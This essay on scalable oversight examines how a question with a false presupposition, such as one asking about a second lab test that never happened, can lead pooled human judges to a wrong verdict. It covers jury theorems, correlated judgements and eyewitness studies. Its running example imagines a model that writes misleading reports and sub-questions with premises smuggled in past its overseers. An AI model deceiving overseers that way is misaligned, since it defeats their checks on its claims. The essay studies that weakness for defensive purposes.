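# Why several human judges can accept the same false presupposition, and what pooling their answers can and cannot fix

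## Checking questions, presuppositions and the reasons for asking several judges

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems on tasks where the system knows more than they do. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The general idea is to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. An overseer (the person or procedure in charge of the checking) might ask somebody about one step of a forty-page argument instead of asking whether the whole argument is right. The question about that step is called a sub-question, and in some schemes a model writes it. The overseer may then put it to several people and pool their answers, so that one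 person's mistake does not decide the result.

Pooling judges' answers does little to correct a mistake in the question itself. A question can take something false for granted, and all the judges read the same words. If the wording leads most of them to accept the false assumption, a majority vote confirms the mistake. Philosophers and linguists call this feature of language presupposition and have studied it for over a century.

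### A question about a test that never took place

Suppose a laboratory has measured the lead in a town's water. The reading is 8 units against a legal limit of 10, with a margin of error of 2.5, so the true figure could be as high as 10.5. The laboratory ran only one test. A model writes a report arguing that the water is safe because the second test reduced the margin of error enough to rule out a true figure above the limit. The overseer does not want to show a judge the whole report, so he sends one sub-question: "How much did the second test reduce the error?"

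A judge who knows some statistics can answer this fairly well. Averaging two independent and equally good measurements divides the margin of error by the square root of two, which reduces it from 2.5 to about 1.8, a cut of roughly 30%. The highest plausible figure becomes 9.8 and the step passes. Another judge suspects that both tests used the same faulty instrument and answers "hardly at all", so the step fails. But the overseer now believes that the laboratory tested twice and gained little by it, and a later step of the argument (say, that two tests both came in under the limit) can still rely on the test that never happened. Even the answer "by nothing" implies that someone ran a second test, so a judge cannot deny the test by writing a figure in the box.

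The second test is for a false presupposition. If a conclusion depends on one that nobody has asked the judges about, that presupposition is a smuggled premise.

### How to find a presupposition

A presupposition is something that a sentence or question takes for granted rather than asserts or asks. The usual way to find one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains, is to negate the sentence and see what still follows. "The second test reduced the error" implies that there was a second test and that the error became smaller. "The second test did not reduce the error" still implies that there was a second test, but not that the error became smaller. The same is true of "Did the second test reduce the error?" and "If the second test reduced the error, the water is safe". Ordinary consequences of a sentence do not normally remain when it is negated, turned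 into a question or put after "if".

The encyclopedia advises trying several of these frames, because negation alone can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, while "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't. For a checking question, the relevant frame is the interrogative one.

Particular words and constructions, known as triggers, bring presuppositions with them. The encyclopedia lists ten classes and calls them a small sample. Three are easy to picture in questions about a technical report:

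| Trigger | Example | What both "yes" and "no" leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the …") | Did the second test reduce the error? | There was a second test |
| Clause of time ("when", "before", "after") | Did the reading change when the laboratory replaced the filter? | The laboratory replaced the filter |
| Verb of stopping or continuing | Has the instrument stopped drifting? | The instrument used to drift |

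### Why listeners let presuppositions pass

Listeners often accept presuppositions that are new to them, and they are usually right to. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) discusses an example in which Alice tells Bob that she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know that Alice had a sister, but he can tell that she is taking it for granted. People generally know whether they have sisters, so he comes to believe it, and they can go on to discuss whether the sister could take a bus. That Alice has a sister is now part of the common ground, Stalnaker's term for what everyone in the conversation accepts for its purposes, believes that everyone accepts, believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts, and so on.

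Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named this adjustment accommodation and gave a rule for it. If someone says something that requires a presupposition not already in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and other things being equal. He observes that the score of a conversation tends to change so that whatever people say counts as correct play, unlike in baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not make the count four. Lewis adds the condition that nobody objects, and a judge who fills in the box has not objected.

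Bob's reasoning depends on Alice knowing the facts and being honest about them. A judge who reads "the second test" makes a similar assumption about whoever wrote the question. That is sensible in ordinary conversation, but in oversight the wording came from the model, and the overseer is asking because nobody yet knows how far to trust the model's account. Making the assumption there comes close to assuming the answer.

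The linguist von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, describes two circumstances in which a speaker can convey new information this way. In one, the listeners have no view on the point, assume the speaker knows, and trust the speaker. In the other, they would rather not challenge it, because the point is irrelevant to their concerns and they want the conversation to run smoothly. A judge with two hundred sub-questions left to answer plausibly has reasons of the second kind.

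People can go along with a presupposition without believing it. In Stalnaker's example, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob can correct her or just give the age. For Stalnaker, to accept something is to treat it as true for some purpose, so the common ground can include things a participant knows are false. An overseer who sees only the age Bob gives cannot tell whether he noticed the mistake.

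Listeners do not accept every presupposition. Kissine and Pantazi (2021), in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, compare a colleague who is late because her car would not start with one who is late because her camel would not wake up. Listeners accept that the first colleague has a car but balk at the second having a camel. A second laboratory test is as ordinary as the car, since laboratories repeat tests every day, and nothing about the phrase gives listeners a reason to question it. Implausibility therefore offers some protection against wild premises but very little against ordinary ones, which are the ones a misleading argument would use anyway.

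Triggers also differ. In some studies, speakers found definite descriptions and the word "too" less acceptable than possessives such as "my dog" when the listener had to accommodate the presupposition. But as Kissine and Pantazi point out, those studies measured whether people thought a sentence fitted its context, not whether they would accept the presupposition themselves, so the results are less reassuring about "the second test" than they sound.

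### What it takes to object

A listener who objects to a presupposition has to interrupt the conversation. Von Fintel turned this into a test, in which content is presupposed if "Hey, wait a minute" is a fitting reply to it. In Kissine and Pantazi's example, a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé will move to Seattle the following week. The father can reply, "Hey! Wait a minute. I didn't know that you had a fiancé." The same opening followed by "I didn't know that you were moving to Seattle" sounds wrong, because the move is what she was telling him. For the water report, the fitting reply would be "Wait a minute, was there a second test?", which does not answer the sub-question.

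Disagreeing with a sentence does not challenge its presupposition. In a Stanford course handout, Potts lists replies to "Sam quit smoking". Someone who answers "No", "Wrong" or "I doubt it" still seems to assume that Sam once smoked, and to dispute that they have to stop the conversation first ("Just a second: Sam never smoked!"). According to the University of Edinburgh's *Presupposition*, a page for students, a conversation in which a presupposition fails either derails or carries on by accommodation. A judge filling in a form with two buttons has no way to interrupt, which leaves only accommodation.

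A judge who knows there was only one test has no clearly right button to press when asked "Did the second test reduce the error?" The encyclopedia sets out the classic dispute over a similar case, "The King of France is bald". Bertrand Russell held that the sentence is false, because part of its meaning is that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson held that it may be neither true nor false. If Strawson is right, neither button is correct. If Russell is right, "no" is correct, but an overseer will read it as "there was a second test and it didn't help". Either way, the form doesn't record the judge's objection that there was no second test.

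In speech, a person can make clear what a "no" means by adding a reason, as in the encyclopedia's example of a reply to a question about who stole some tarts, "Certainly not: there is no knave here". A comment box would let judges do the same. Two extra buttons might work better, one for "there was no such test" and one for "I cannot tell whether there was", because they would separate judges who reject the presupposition from those who are unsure about it.

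### Judges who know and judges who cannot know

A judge who answers "about 30%" with the laboratory's log open, or ten minutes after reading it, knew that the log shows one test and failed to use that fact. Perhaps the square root took up all the judge's attention. Masia (2023), in *Recalling presupposed information*, argues that presupposed content does not attract attention or prompt analysis, and cites von Fintel's remark that hearers take a presupposition as satisfied instead of checking. Or perhaps the judge noticed the problem and let it go, like Bob with the baby. Either way, the judge has the knowledge, and a warning, more time or a more observant colleague might prompt the judge to use it.

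A judge who is given only the sub-question and the report sentence it came from cannot know how many tests there were, and so goes by the wording. This is von Fintel's case of the trusting listener. Care helps a little, because a careful judge may ask whether there was a second test, but the judge needs the log to find out that there was not. Asking a hundred more judges would not help if they saw only the same two lines.

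A judge may accept a false presupposition not only when they cannot know it is false, but also when they have seen evidence against it. The MIT lecture notes *Lewis* include a query about this in connection with the rule of accommodation: a required presupposition might fill a void, but do people reject prior beliefs for its sake? Kissine and Pantazi, reviewing experiments on eyewitness memory, think that people sometimes do, and that they accommodate presuppositions at odds with what they have seen. Both cases therefore need attention, and they need different remedies.

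Breaking an argument into steps probably leaves more judges unable to know whether a presupposition is true. A sub-question is easy partly because the judge doesn't see the other thirty-nine pages, but those pages may include the number of tests. An overseer can attach the relevant records but has to guess which ones they are, and this is hardest when nobody has thought to doubt the premise.

### Three ways of asking again

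One reason to ask several judges is that some errors differ from person to person. UK AISI's list of what can go wrong with human judgement includes idiosyncratic prior beliefs and limited attention, alongside systematic biases and flaws in reasoning. If one judge overrates laboratories and another underrates them, their errors pull in opposite directions and the pooled answer is better than either judge's. A classical theorem about majority votes makes this precise for judges who err independently. Some protocols also treat a human answer as a random draw and sample it repeatedly to learn what people would usually reply. UK AISI presents it as an open question whether combining several raters' answers, weighted by their confidence, would improve alignment.

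"Asking again" can mean several things, though, and they remove different errors.

An overseer can put the same wording to more judges to deal with errors that vary between people, such as misreadings and gaps in knowledge. One of the judges may also notice the missing test, provided that they have a way to know about it and the form lets them report it. But adding judges doesn't make the wording any less likely to lead each of them to accept the false presupposition.

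The overseer can also ask the same judge again, which catches momentary lapses such as a slip in arithmetic. This looks like a weak check on a presupposition, and Lewis's rule suggests why. Once the judge has answered without objecting, the second test is already an accepted part of the conversation, so the repeated question doesn't require the judge to accept anything new. The two answers may agree only because the judge accepted the premise the first time.

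The remaining option is to ask about the same matter in different words. This helps only if the new wording moves the doubtful premise from the background into the part that the judge has to answer. "How many tests did the laboratory run?" does this. A judge with the log will answer "one", and a judge without it can at least see what information is missing. "Was the error smaller after the second test?" doesn't help, because it is worded differently from the original but presupposes the same thing.

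Nobody can do this for every premise. The encyclopedia entry notes that one of its own short sentences presupposes, among other things, that there was a time when it was written, that it had more than one author and that it would have at least two readers. An overseer has to choose which presuppositions to turn into questions, and there seems to be little evidence to guide that choice. UK AISI says it knows of no prior work on how small changes in input affect human oversight protocols, and rewording a sub-question would be one such change. It also matters who does the rewording, because if the model that invented the second test writes the alternatives too, the phrase may appear in all of them.

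## What a majority vote does when every judge reads the same wording

The usual argument for asking several judges goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that the voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely, and that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. Under those conditions, among groups of odd size (which avoid ties), a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up correct.

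In the water report example, suppose the overseer's form has an extra button for "There was no second test". A judge can then either object or answer, and objecting is correct. The detection rate is the share of judges who object to a false presupposition when the form lets them, and the acceptance rate is the share who answer anyway.

### Adding judges at 60% and at 40%

Take a detection rate of 60% and judges who err independently. One judge catches the missing test 60% of the time. In a panel of five, at least three have to object, and the chance of that is

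10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683,

where the 10 and the 5 count the ways of picking which three or which four judges object. With 101 judges, at least 51 have to object, and the chance rises to about 98%. At a detection rate of 40% the same calculation gives the opposite trend.

| Judges | Majority objects, detection rate 60% | Majority objects, detection rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
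| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As a panel grows, the share of judges who object approaches the detection rate. If that rate is 40%, a correct majority requires a lucky draw of attentive judges, which becomes less likely with each increase in panel size, so an overseer who distrusts the panel and recruits more people makes the result worse. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, bounds how quickly this happens. With n judges and a detection rate p below one half, the majority is right with probability at most e to the power −2n(½ − p)². Panels with detection rates well below 50% therefore go wrong quickly as they grow, while those near 50% change slowly in either direction.

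The threshold is one half only because there are two options. The encyclopedia cites a 2001 theorem by List and Goodin for votes among several options, where the most popular option wins. Each judge then only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Suppose 40% of judges object to the question, 35% answer "about 30%" and 25% answer "hardly at all". The objection wins if the overseer counts the three responses separately, but loses if she first asks whether most judges accepted the question, because 60% answered it.

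Averaging the judges' figures avoids the threshold, but it works only if their errors cancel out around the true value. There is no true value for how much a nonexistent test reduced the error, so averaging a thousand figures gives only a stable estimate of what the phrase suggests to people.

### What correlation does to the vote share

Both columns of the table assume independent judges, so the 40% panel fails even without correlation. Correlation between judges causes a different problem.

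Score each judge 1 for objecting and 0 for answering. With a detection rate of p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p). The vote share is the average of n such scores, so its variance is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances. There are also n(n − 1) covariances between different judges, each equal to r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between any two judges. Adding up and dividing gives

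variance of the vote share = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

When the judges are independent, r is zero, so the variance is p(1 − p)/n and approaches zero as the panel grows. Adding judges whose answers are correlated cannot reduce the variance below r × p(1 − p).

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose vote share would vary this much. Setting p(1 − p)/m equal to the expression above and solving for m gives

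m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

which approaches 1/r as n grows. With r = 0.3, five judges count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, and a hundred count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The ceiling is 3.33. The overseer who pays for ninety-five extra judges gets the equivalent of one more. Even at a correlation of 0.1, by Aksu's calculation, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler had examined limits of this kind in 1985, for a decision-maker who consults sources whose errors are dependent.

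The effective number of judges measures how much the vote share varies from one panel to the next, not whether it varies around 60% or 40%. When the average share is below one half, more variation makes a correct majority more likely. If 101 judges each detect the false presupposition 40% of the time and always vote alike, the majority is right 40% of the time, just as a single judge would be. If they err independently, the majority is right 2% of the time. Correlation therefore makes a good panel less accurate and a bad one more accurate, which is a reason to treat "the judges' errors are correlated" and "most judges get this wrong" as separate problems.

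### A detection rate for each wording

In this model, the wording varies. For each wording w, let the detection rate p(w) be the share of all potential judges who would object to the false presupposition when it is worded that way. Judges who read the same wording err independently, because the remaining differences between them are private, such as how well they slept or how fast they read. Aksu proves the results below for any shared factor, which here is the wording.

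Across many wordings, two judges' votes are correlated even though neither affects the other. If one judge misses the false premise, that is some evidence that the wording hides it well, and so the other judge has probably missed it too. The covariance between their scores is the average of p(w)² minus the square of the average of p(w), which is the variance of p(w). If p now stands for the average detection rate over all wordings, the correlation is

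r = variance of p(w) / [p(1 − p)].

In a very large panel, the share of judges who object to a wording w is p(w). The majority vote therefore fails exactly when p(w) is below one half, and is a coin toss when p(w) equals one half. Over many sub-questions, the panel's failure rate is the proportion of wordings with p(w) below one half, which r alone does not determine.

Two invented sets of wordings show how much majority-vote results can differ. In the set without traps, half the wordings have a detection rate of 55% and half have 85%. In the set with traps, one wording in five has a detection rate of 40% and the other four have 77.5%. Both sets have an average detection rate of 70%, a correlation of about 0.11 between judges, and a limit of about 9.3 on the effective number of judges.

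| Judges | Majority objects, no traps | Majority objects, one wording in five a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 78% | 80% |
| 21 | 84% | 83% |
| 101 | 92% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Without traps, correlation only slows the panel down. The 55% wordings need a lot of judges before the majority is dependable, but they do get there, and so correlation alone need not defeat a large panel. With traps, extra judges help at first because they remove stray errors on the easy wordings. After that, the main effect of adding people is to make the panel lose the 40% wordings more reliably, and its performance falls back to 80%. A trial with five judges would have ranked the two sets the wrong way round. (The opposite pattern is possible too: Kaniovski (2008) proves a theorem in which enlarging a positively correlated jury can do harm up to a certain size and good beyond it.)

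An overseer who knows only the average and the correlation can't determine the failure rate precisely. An average of 70% and a correlation of 0.11 are compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 36%, by Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far below its mean.

Some models predict more remaining error because they assume a particular shape for the spread of p(w). Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each voter a hidden score that is partly shared and follows a bell curve. In their model, any positive correlation leaves even an infinitely large majority with an error rate of Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores (which is not the same number as r). If each voter is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.3,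 the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. Some error remains because a bell curve has tails, so the model always includes some cases that nearly every voter gets wrong. The formula cannot show whether p(w) has such tails for real wordings.

An overseer also learns little from how strongly the judges agree. If 95 out of 100 answer without objecting, they may have influenced one another, they may have judged independently with p(w) at 5%, or there may have been a second test and nearly everyone is right to say so. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, makes this point about courts. An observer can often see that the circumstances push voters strongly towards one verdict, and can infer that their accuracy is close to either one or zero, but would have to know the right verdict already to tell which.

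In this model, one remedy is to give each judge a separately drawn wording. Their votes would then be independent again, with a detection rate equal to the average. That average is 70% in both invented sets, so a panel of 101 would object more than 99.9% of the time. But this works only because the average is above one half. If it were below, a large panel with mixed wordings would fail on every question, including those where a single good wording would have produced a majority objection. Mixing also helps little if every paraphrase still takes the second test for granted.

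### Judges who never meet

Judges who work alone can still give dependent answers. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) separates two senses of independence. Opinions are causally independent when none affects another, and probabilistically independent when none is evidence about another. Suppose jurors think better of the defendant on sunny days. Even if they never speak to each other, one juror's vote for innocence is evidence that the sun is out, and therefore that the next juror will vote the same way. Secret ballots and separate rooms don't remove this dependence, because the weather is a common cause of both votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a shared language and shared concepts among such common causes, and the wording of a sub-question is a very direct example.

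In theory, the remedy is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that phenomena which do not affect each other are independent once their common causes are held fixed. The wording-by-wording model relies on this principle when it treats judges as independent given w, which is justified only if w covers everything the judges share. If they all took the same training course or read the same misleading extract from the report, w must include that too. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider this perhaps the easiest kind of independence to justify, but add that it does not readily support the conclusion that crowds are wise.

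Earlier models of dependent votes gave more favorable results. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (working paper 1991, article 1992), the economist Krishna Ladha described voters by their pairwise correlations and was interested in how free speech keeps those correlations low. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List 2002) places Ladha's model among those in which the majority still converges on the truth as long as the votes are not too highly correlated. In those models, dependence mostly changes how fast the majority converges.

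Dietrich and List change the limit that the majority approaches as the jury grows. In their model, jurors learn about the truth only through one shared body of evidence, and they vote on how strong it is. For any body of evidence there is an ideal verdict, the one a perfect interpreter would give without knowing the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching it, perhaps 95% if the evidence is overwhelming and 55% if it is thin. As the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to reach the ideal verdict, but that verdict is right only if the evidence is not misleading. In their example, the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. Even a thousand excellent jurors will convict that person, because they all look at the same misleading hair.

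Judges who see only the sub-question and the report sentence it came from are in this position. For a reader with no reason to distrust those two lines, the ideal verdict is that a second test took place, and a larger panel gets closer to that verdict. Dietrich and List contrast this with jurors who each hold a separate item of evidence, where the classical theorem does apply. For the water report, each judge would check a different record, such as the log, the invoice or the technician's diary.

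Their model does not cover the judge who has the log open and still answers "about 30%". The ideal verdict in that case is an objection, and the panel fails because the wording has led most judges away from it. The model rules this out by assuming that each judge has a better than even chance of reaching the ideal verdict. Dietrich's later paper allows for this case. It treats as misleading both evidence that points the wrong way and circumstances that impair judgement without being evidence, such as birdsong that makes a court optimistic about a guilty man. A phrase like "the second test" can mislead in both ways at once, because it is a hint from somebody who seems to know and it also draws attention to the size of the reduction.

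Real panels may contain both kinds of judge, and the verdict then depends heavily on the mix. Suppose 30 judges have the log and 90% of them object, while 71 others have only the two lines and 10% of them object. About 34 of the 101 object, so the majority accepts the test. The 30 alone would almost certainly have rejected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent members helps to cancel individual errors but lowers the average competence. Here the average falls far too much for the cancelling to make up for it.

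### The reply that most questions are easy

Defenders of majority judgement can grant nearly all of this. Their best answer is that misleading cases are a minority. Dietrich accepts that for any natural class of problems, such as all the criminal cases before a court, most voters are probably right more often than wrong. He adds that the reverse would not last, because a person who noticed he was usually wrong could start voting against his own opinion. Hawthorne, who defends voting as a way to identify policies that serve the public good, uses versions of Condorcet's theorem in which the average voter need only be slightly better than chance.

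Dietrich shows that the theorem's two conditions, independence and better-than-even accuracy, are plausible under different readings of "probability". Voters are plausibly independent on a fixed problem, with its particular evidence and wording, but nobody can be sure that they are more often right than wrong on it. Their average accuracy is plausibly above one half when the problem is drawn at random from a large class, but then they are no longer independent, because learning that 99 voters got it wrong makes it likely that the problem is misleading and that the hundredth got it wrong too. An argument that takes accuracy from one reading and independence from the other reaches a stronger conclusion than either reading supports.

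A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann supports a more modest claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, voters need only be independent once their common causes are fixed, and have what the entry calls a tendency to competence. They have this tendency if an accuracy of 60% is at least as common across problems as one of 40%, an accuracy of 55% at least as common as one of 45%, and so on for every distance from one half. Larger groups then never do worse than smaller ones. Their reliability rises towards the proportion of problems on which the circumstances favour the correct answer, plus half the proportion on which they favour neither answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it is success enough for a group to do as well as its circumstances allow. The invented set with traps doesn't meet the condition because it has wordings at 40% and none at 60%, which is why its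 panels did worse with 101 judges than with 21.

This is a good defence of majority voting as a general policy, but a weaker defence of any single verdict. If an overseer has to settle thousands of sub-questions and most of their wordings are harmless, a panel will usually do better than one person, and she may be willing to accept the occasional trap. But in oversight, a conclusion often depends on many verdicts all being right. Aksu's rule for work done in stages is that if a conclusion needs every step to be right and the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. A panel that gives the right verdict on 95% of sub-questions would then get all forty steps of an argument right only about 13% of the time.

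The defence also depends on the class of questions. People may do well on sub-questions in general but badly on those that contain a false presupposition in ordinary words, just as jurors in the encyclopedia's example may do well overall but badly when a lying witness seems honest. Experiments with eyewitnesses and trick questions have measured how often people object to such presuppositions. Even a high average in those experiments would not show that an overseer's judges will do well, because that depends on the wordings they receive, and a model that writes the sub-questions can change the mix of wordings.

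## Witnesses asked about things that were not there

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied false presuppositions by showing people a film and then asking about things that were not in it. Like the judge who read the laboratory's log ten minutes ago, the witness has already seen the facts. The experimenter tests whether the wording of a question can make him disregard them.

### "A broken headlight" and "the broken headlight"

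Loftus and Zanni (1975), in *Eyewitness Testimony*, changed a single word. In their first experiment, 100 students watched a short film of a multiple-car accident and then filled in a questionnaire. Three of its 22 questions concerned things that did not appear in the film. Half the students read "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?" As Loftus explains in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), the second version in effect tells the witness that there was a broken headlight and asks whether he happened to see it. A second experiment repeated the comparison with another film and 60 people. These were the answers about absent things:

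| Answer | First film, "a" | First film, "the" | Second film, "a" | Second film, "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7% | 15% | 6% | 20% |
| I don't know | 38% | 13% | 38% | 11% |
| No (the remainder) | 55% | 72% | 56% | 69% |

The wording with "the" doubled the false reports in one experiment and more than tripled them in the other. But no more than one witness in five said yes under either wording, so a majority vote would still have been correct.

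The change in "I don't know" answers was larger. About 25 fewer witnesses in every hundred gave that answer when the question used "the" instead of "a", and "no" answers rose by most of that amount. An overseer can't count these "no" answers as objections, even though the headlight wasn't there, because answering "no" to "Did you see the broken headlight?" leaves in place the presupposition that there was one.

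An overseer can use the judges' doubt to decide whether the panel knows enough to vote. Suppose she looks up the records whenever more than a quarter of the judges are unsure. She would look them up in both experiments when the question used "a", but in neither when it used "the", although the witnesses had seen the same films. She does worse still if she takes agreement as a sign of reliability. In the first experiment, changing only "a" to "the" raises the share of the most popular answer from 55% to 72%, which makes the panel look better informed. Weighting the answers by confidence doesn't recover the doubt if the judges no longer report it.

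It isn't clear why the doubt disappeared. Perhaps "the" suggests that any observer would have noticed the thing, so a witness who doesn't remember it feels entitled to say "no" instead of "I don't know". If so, the witness is drawing a reasonable inference from a false hint, and a hundred witnesses given the same hint will draw the same inference.

### Five things that were not in the film

Loftus then tested whether a presupposition in one question would turn up in the answer to a later one. In the third experiment of her 1975 paper, 150 students watched a videotape of a car accident in which no barn appeared. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", and asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students in the first group (17.3%) answered yes to "Did you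 see a barn?", compared with 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%).

The word "barn" alone might have produced this result, because a student could dimly remember reading about one. Loftus therefore used three groups of 50 in her fourth experiment. All three watched a film shot from inside a car that eventually hits a baby carriage pushed by a man. One group then answered 40 harmless questions. A second group answered those 40 plus five direct questions about things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" The third group answered the 40 plus five questions that presupposed those things were there, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A week later, everybody answered the direct questions. The table gives the share of each group who said yes.

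| Thing not in the film | No earlier question about it | Earlier direct question | Earlier false presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Center line on the country road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Suppose an overseer polls a large panel of witnesses like those in the last column and takes the majority answer. The panel correctly says there was no bus, truck, center line or barn. But it also reports a woman who did not exist, because 54% of its members remember her. The majority is wrong about her 57% of the time with five witnesses, 79% with 101, and almost always with a large enough panel.

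A very large panel fails on one item in five. As with the invented wordings in the previous section, neither the average error rate of 29.2% nor the correlation between judges (only about 0.08 here) shows this. An overseer who assumed that the average applied to every item would expect a panel of 101 independent judges to go wrong less than once in ten thousand questions.

The 54% who reported the woman with the carriage were 27 people out of 50, and a true rate slightly below one half could easily have produced that result. In the control group, who had read nothing about a woman, 26% reported her anyway, presumably because they expected a woman to be pushing a baby carriage. The false presupposition added 28 percentage points to that, compared with 16 to 22 points on the other four items, where the control rates were close to zero. The wording may have had a somewhat stronger effect on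 this item, but the item came out above one half mainly because a common expectation already accounted for about half of the reports. An overseer looking for dangerous sub-questions might therefore start with the premises that people would guess without being told, which are also the ones a misleading argument could use most easily.

These percentages measure what people reported a week later, not how many accepted the false presupposition when they first read it. Loftus gave them no way to object to the first question. Perhaps nearly all the students who estimated the sports car's speed accepted at the time that there was a barn, and most of them later forgot it or realized there wasn't one. Others may have noticed the mistake and answered anyway. So we can't infer from the 17.3% that 83% of judges would object to a false presupposition when they read it.

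### Falsehoods presupposed and falsehoods asserted

An Italian experiment better measures what people notice at the time. In *Presupposition: accepted information or embraced beliefs?* (*Folia Linguistica*, 2025), Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues first criticise Loftus's fourth experiment because her two kinds of question differ in more than the presupposition. "Did you see a school bus?" is about the bus, while "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" is about the children, so a reader has less reason to think about the bus. Also, the group given direct questions saw the same questions twice, while the other group saw new ones the second time.

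In their own experiment, 86 Italian speakers watched a cartoon in which a cat makes trouble in a bathroom while its owner showers. They then heard recorded sentences about it and marked each one true, false or "I don't know". Six sentences misdescribed the cartoon. One mentioned combs, but the cat eats toothbrushes and there are no combs. Some participants heard this error as an assertion ("There were combs, and the cat didn't like them") and others as a presupposition ("The cat did not like the combs"). The presupposing sentence was spoken with the stress on either "cat" or "combs". Linguists call the stressed, newsworthy part of a sentence its focus, and some have argued that a presupposition in focus loses its force because it draws the listener's attention.

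The researchers scored a correct answer as 1, "I don't know" as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, so the average score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. When the error was in a phrase like "the combs", presupposing it instead of asserting it lowered the average by 33 percentage points if the stress fell elsewhere and by 31 if it fell on the false phrase. The published estimates imply that right answers exceeded wrong ones by about 25 points for the asserted errors and that the two were about equal for the presupposed ones. A large panel deciding between "true" and "false" would on average reject the asserted falsehoods but perform close to chance on the presupposed ones.

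That result is much more worrying than Loftus's, and it comes from people whose only task was to judge whether sentences were true and who could say that they didn't know. But it rests on only three errors of that kind, and the published averages don't show the results for each one. The sentences were also statements, so the effect may be larger or smaller for questions.

Stressing the false phrase made almost no difference to the immediate answers. This suggests that an overseer would gain little from underlining "the second test" in a sub-question.

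A week later the participants heard the same errors again, this time all as plain assertions ("There were combs"). Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 14 points among people who had first heard the error asserted, and by 31 points among those who had first heard it presupposed without stress. Errors in clauses of time, such as "when the cat scratches its nose", also had a more lasting effect when presupposed, by 22 to 24 points, wherever the stress fell.

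Giunta and her colleagues suggest that people accept a presupposition in two separate ways, for the sake of the conversation and as a belief, and that stressing a noun phrase can block the second. They call this speculative, and the evidence for it is thin. After a week, the difference between unstressed noun phrases and assertions was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), nor was the difference between stressed and unstressed noun phrases (p = 0.30).

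### One question after another

Loftus explains her results by proposing that a witness has to picture the relevant part of the scene to answer a question. If he accepts the presupposition, he adds the barn to his picture, and when someone later asks about a barn, he answers from the altered picture. Her first experiment showed that a question's wording can soon affect later answers, although the presupposition there was true. Students who had estimated a car's speed "when it ran the stop sign" were more likely to report seeing the sign nine questions later (53%) than students whose question mentioned only a right turn (35%).

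A false presupposition can shift witnesses' later answers even when they don't repeat it. In the second experiment, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half of them then answered a question about the leader of "the twelve demonstrators" and half about the leader of "the four". A week later, the first group reported an average of 8.85 demonstrators and the second 6.40. Only a tenth of each group answered with the number they had read, and a clear difference remained when Loftus excluded them. The average of the two groups is 7.6, quite close to the true eight, but only because the experimenter had chosen one number four too high and one four too low. An overseer who doesn't know the true number can't choose wordings so that their errors cancel.

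A witness may answer no to a question with a false premise and still later report having seen the thing it presupposed. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, showed students slides of a staged collision and asked, among other things, whether "the bushes on the southeast corner" could have interfered with a driver's view. There were no bushes, but even a student who answered no had to think about the corner with bushes on it. Among students who knew nothing about the source of the questions, 3.5% of the initial answers to four such questions were "yes". Two days later, when asked directly whether they had seen the bushes and the other absent things, the same students said yes to 23.5% of the questions, compared with about 11% in a control group.

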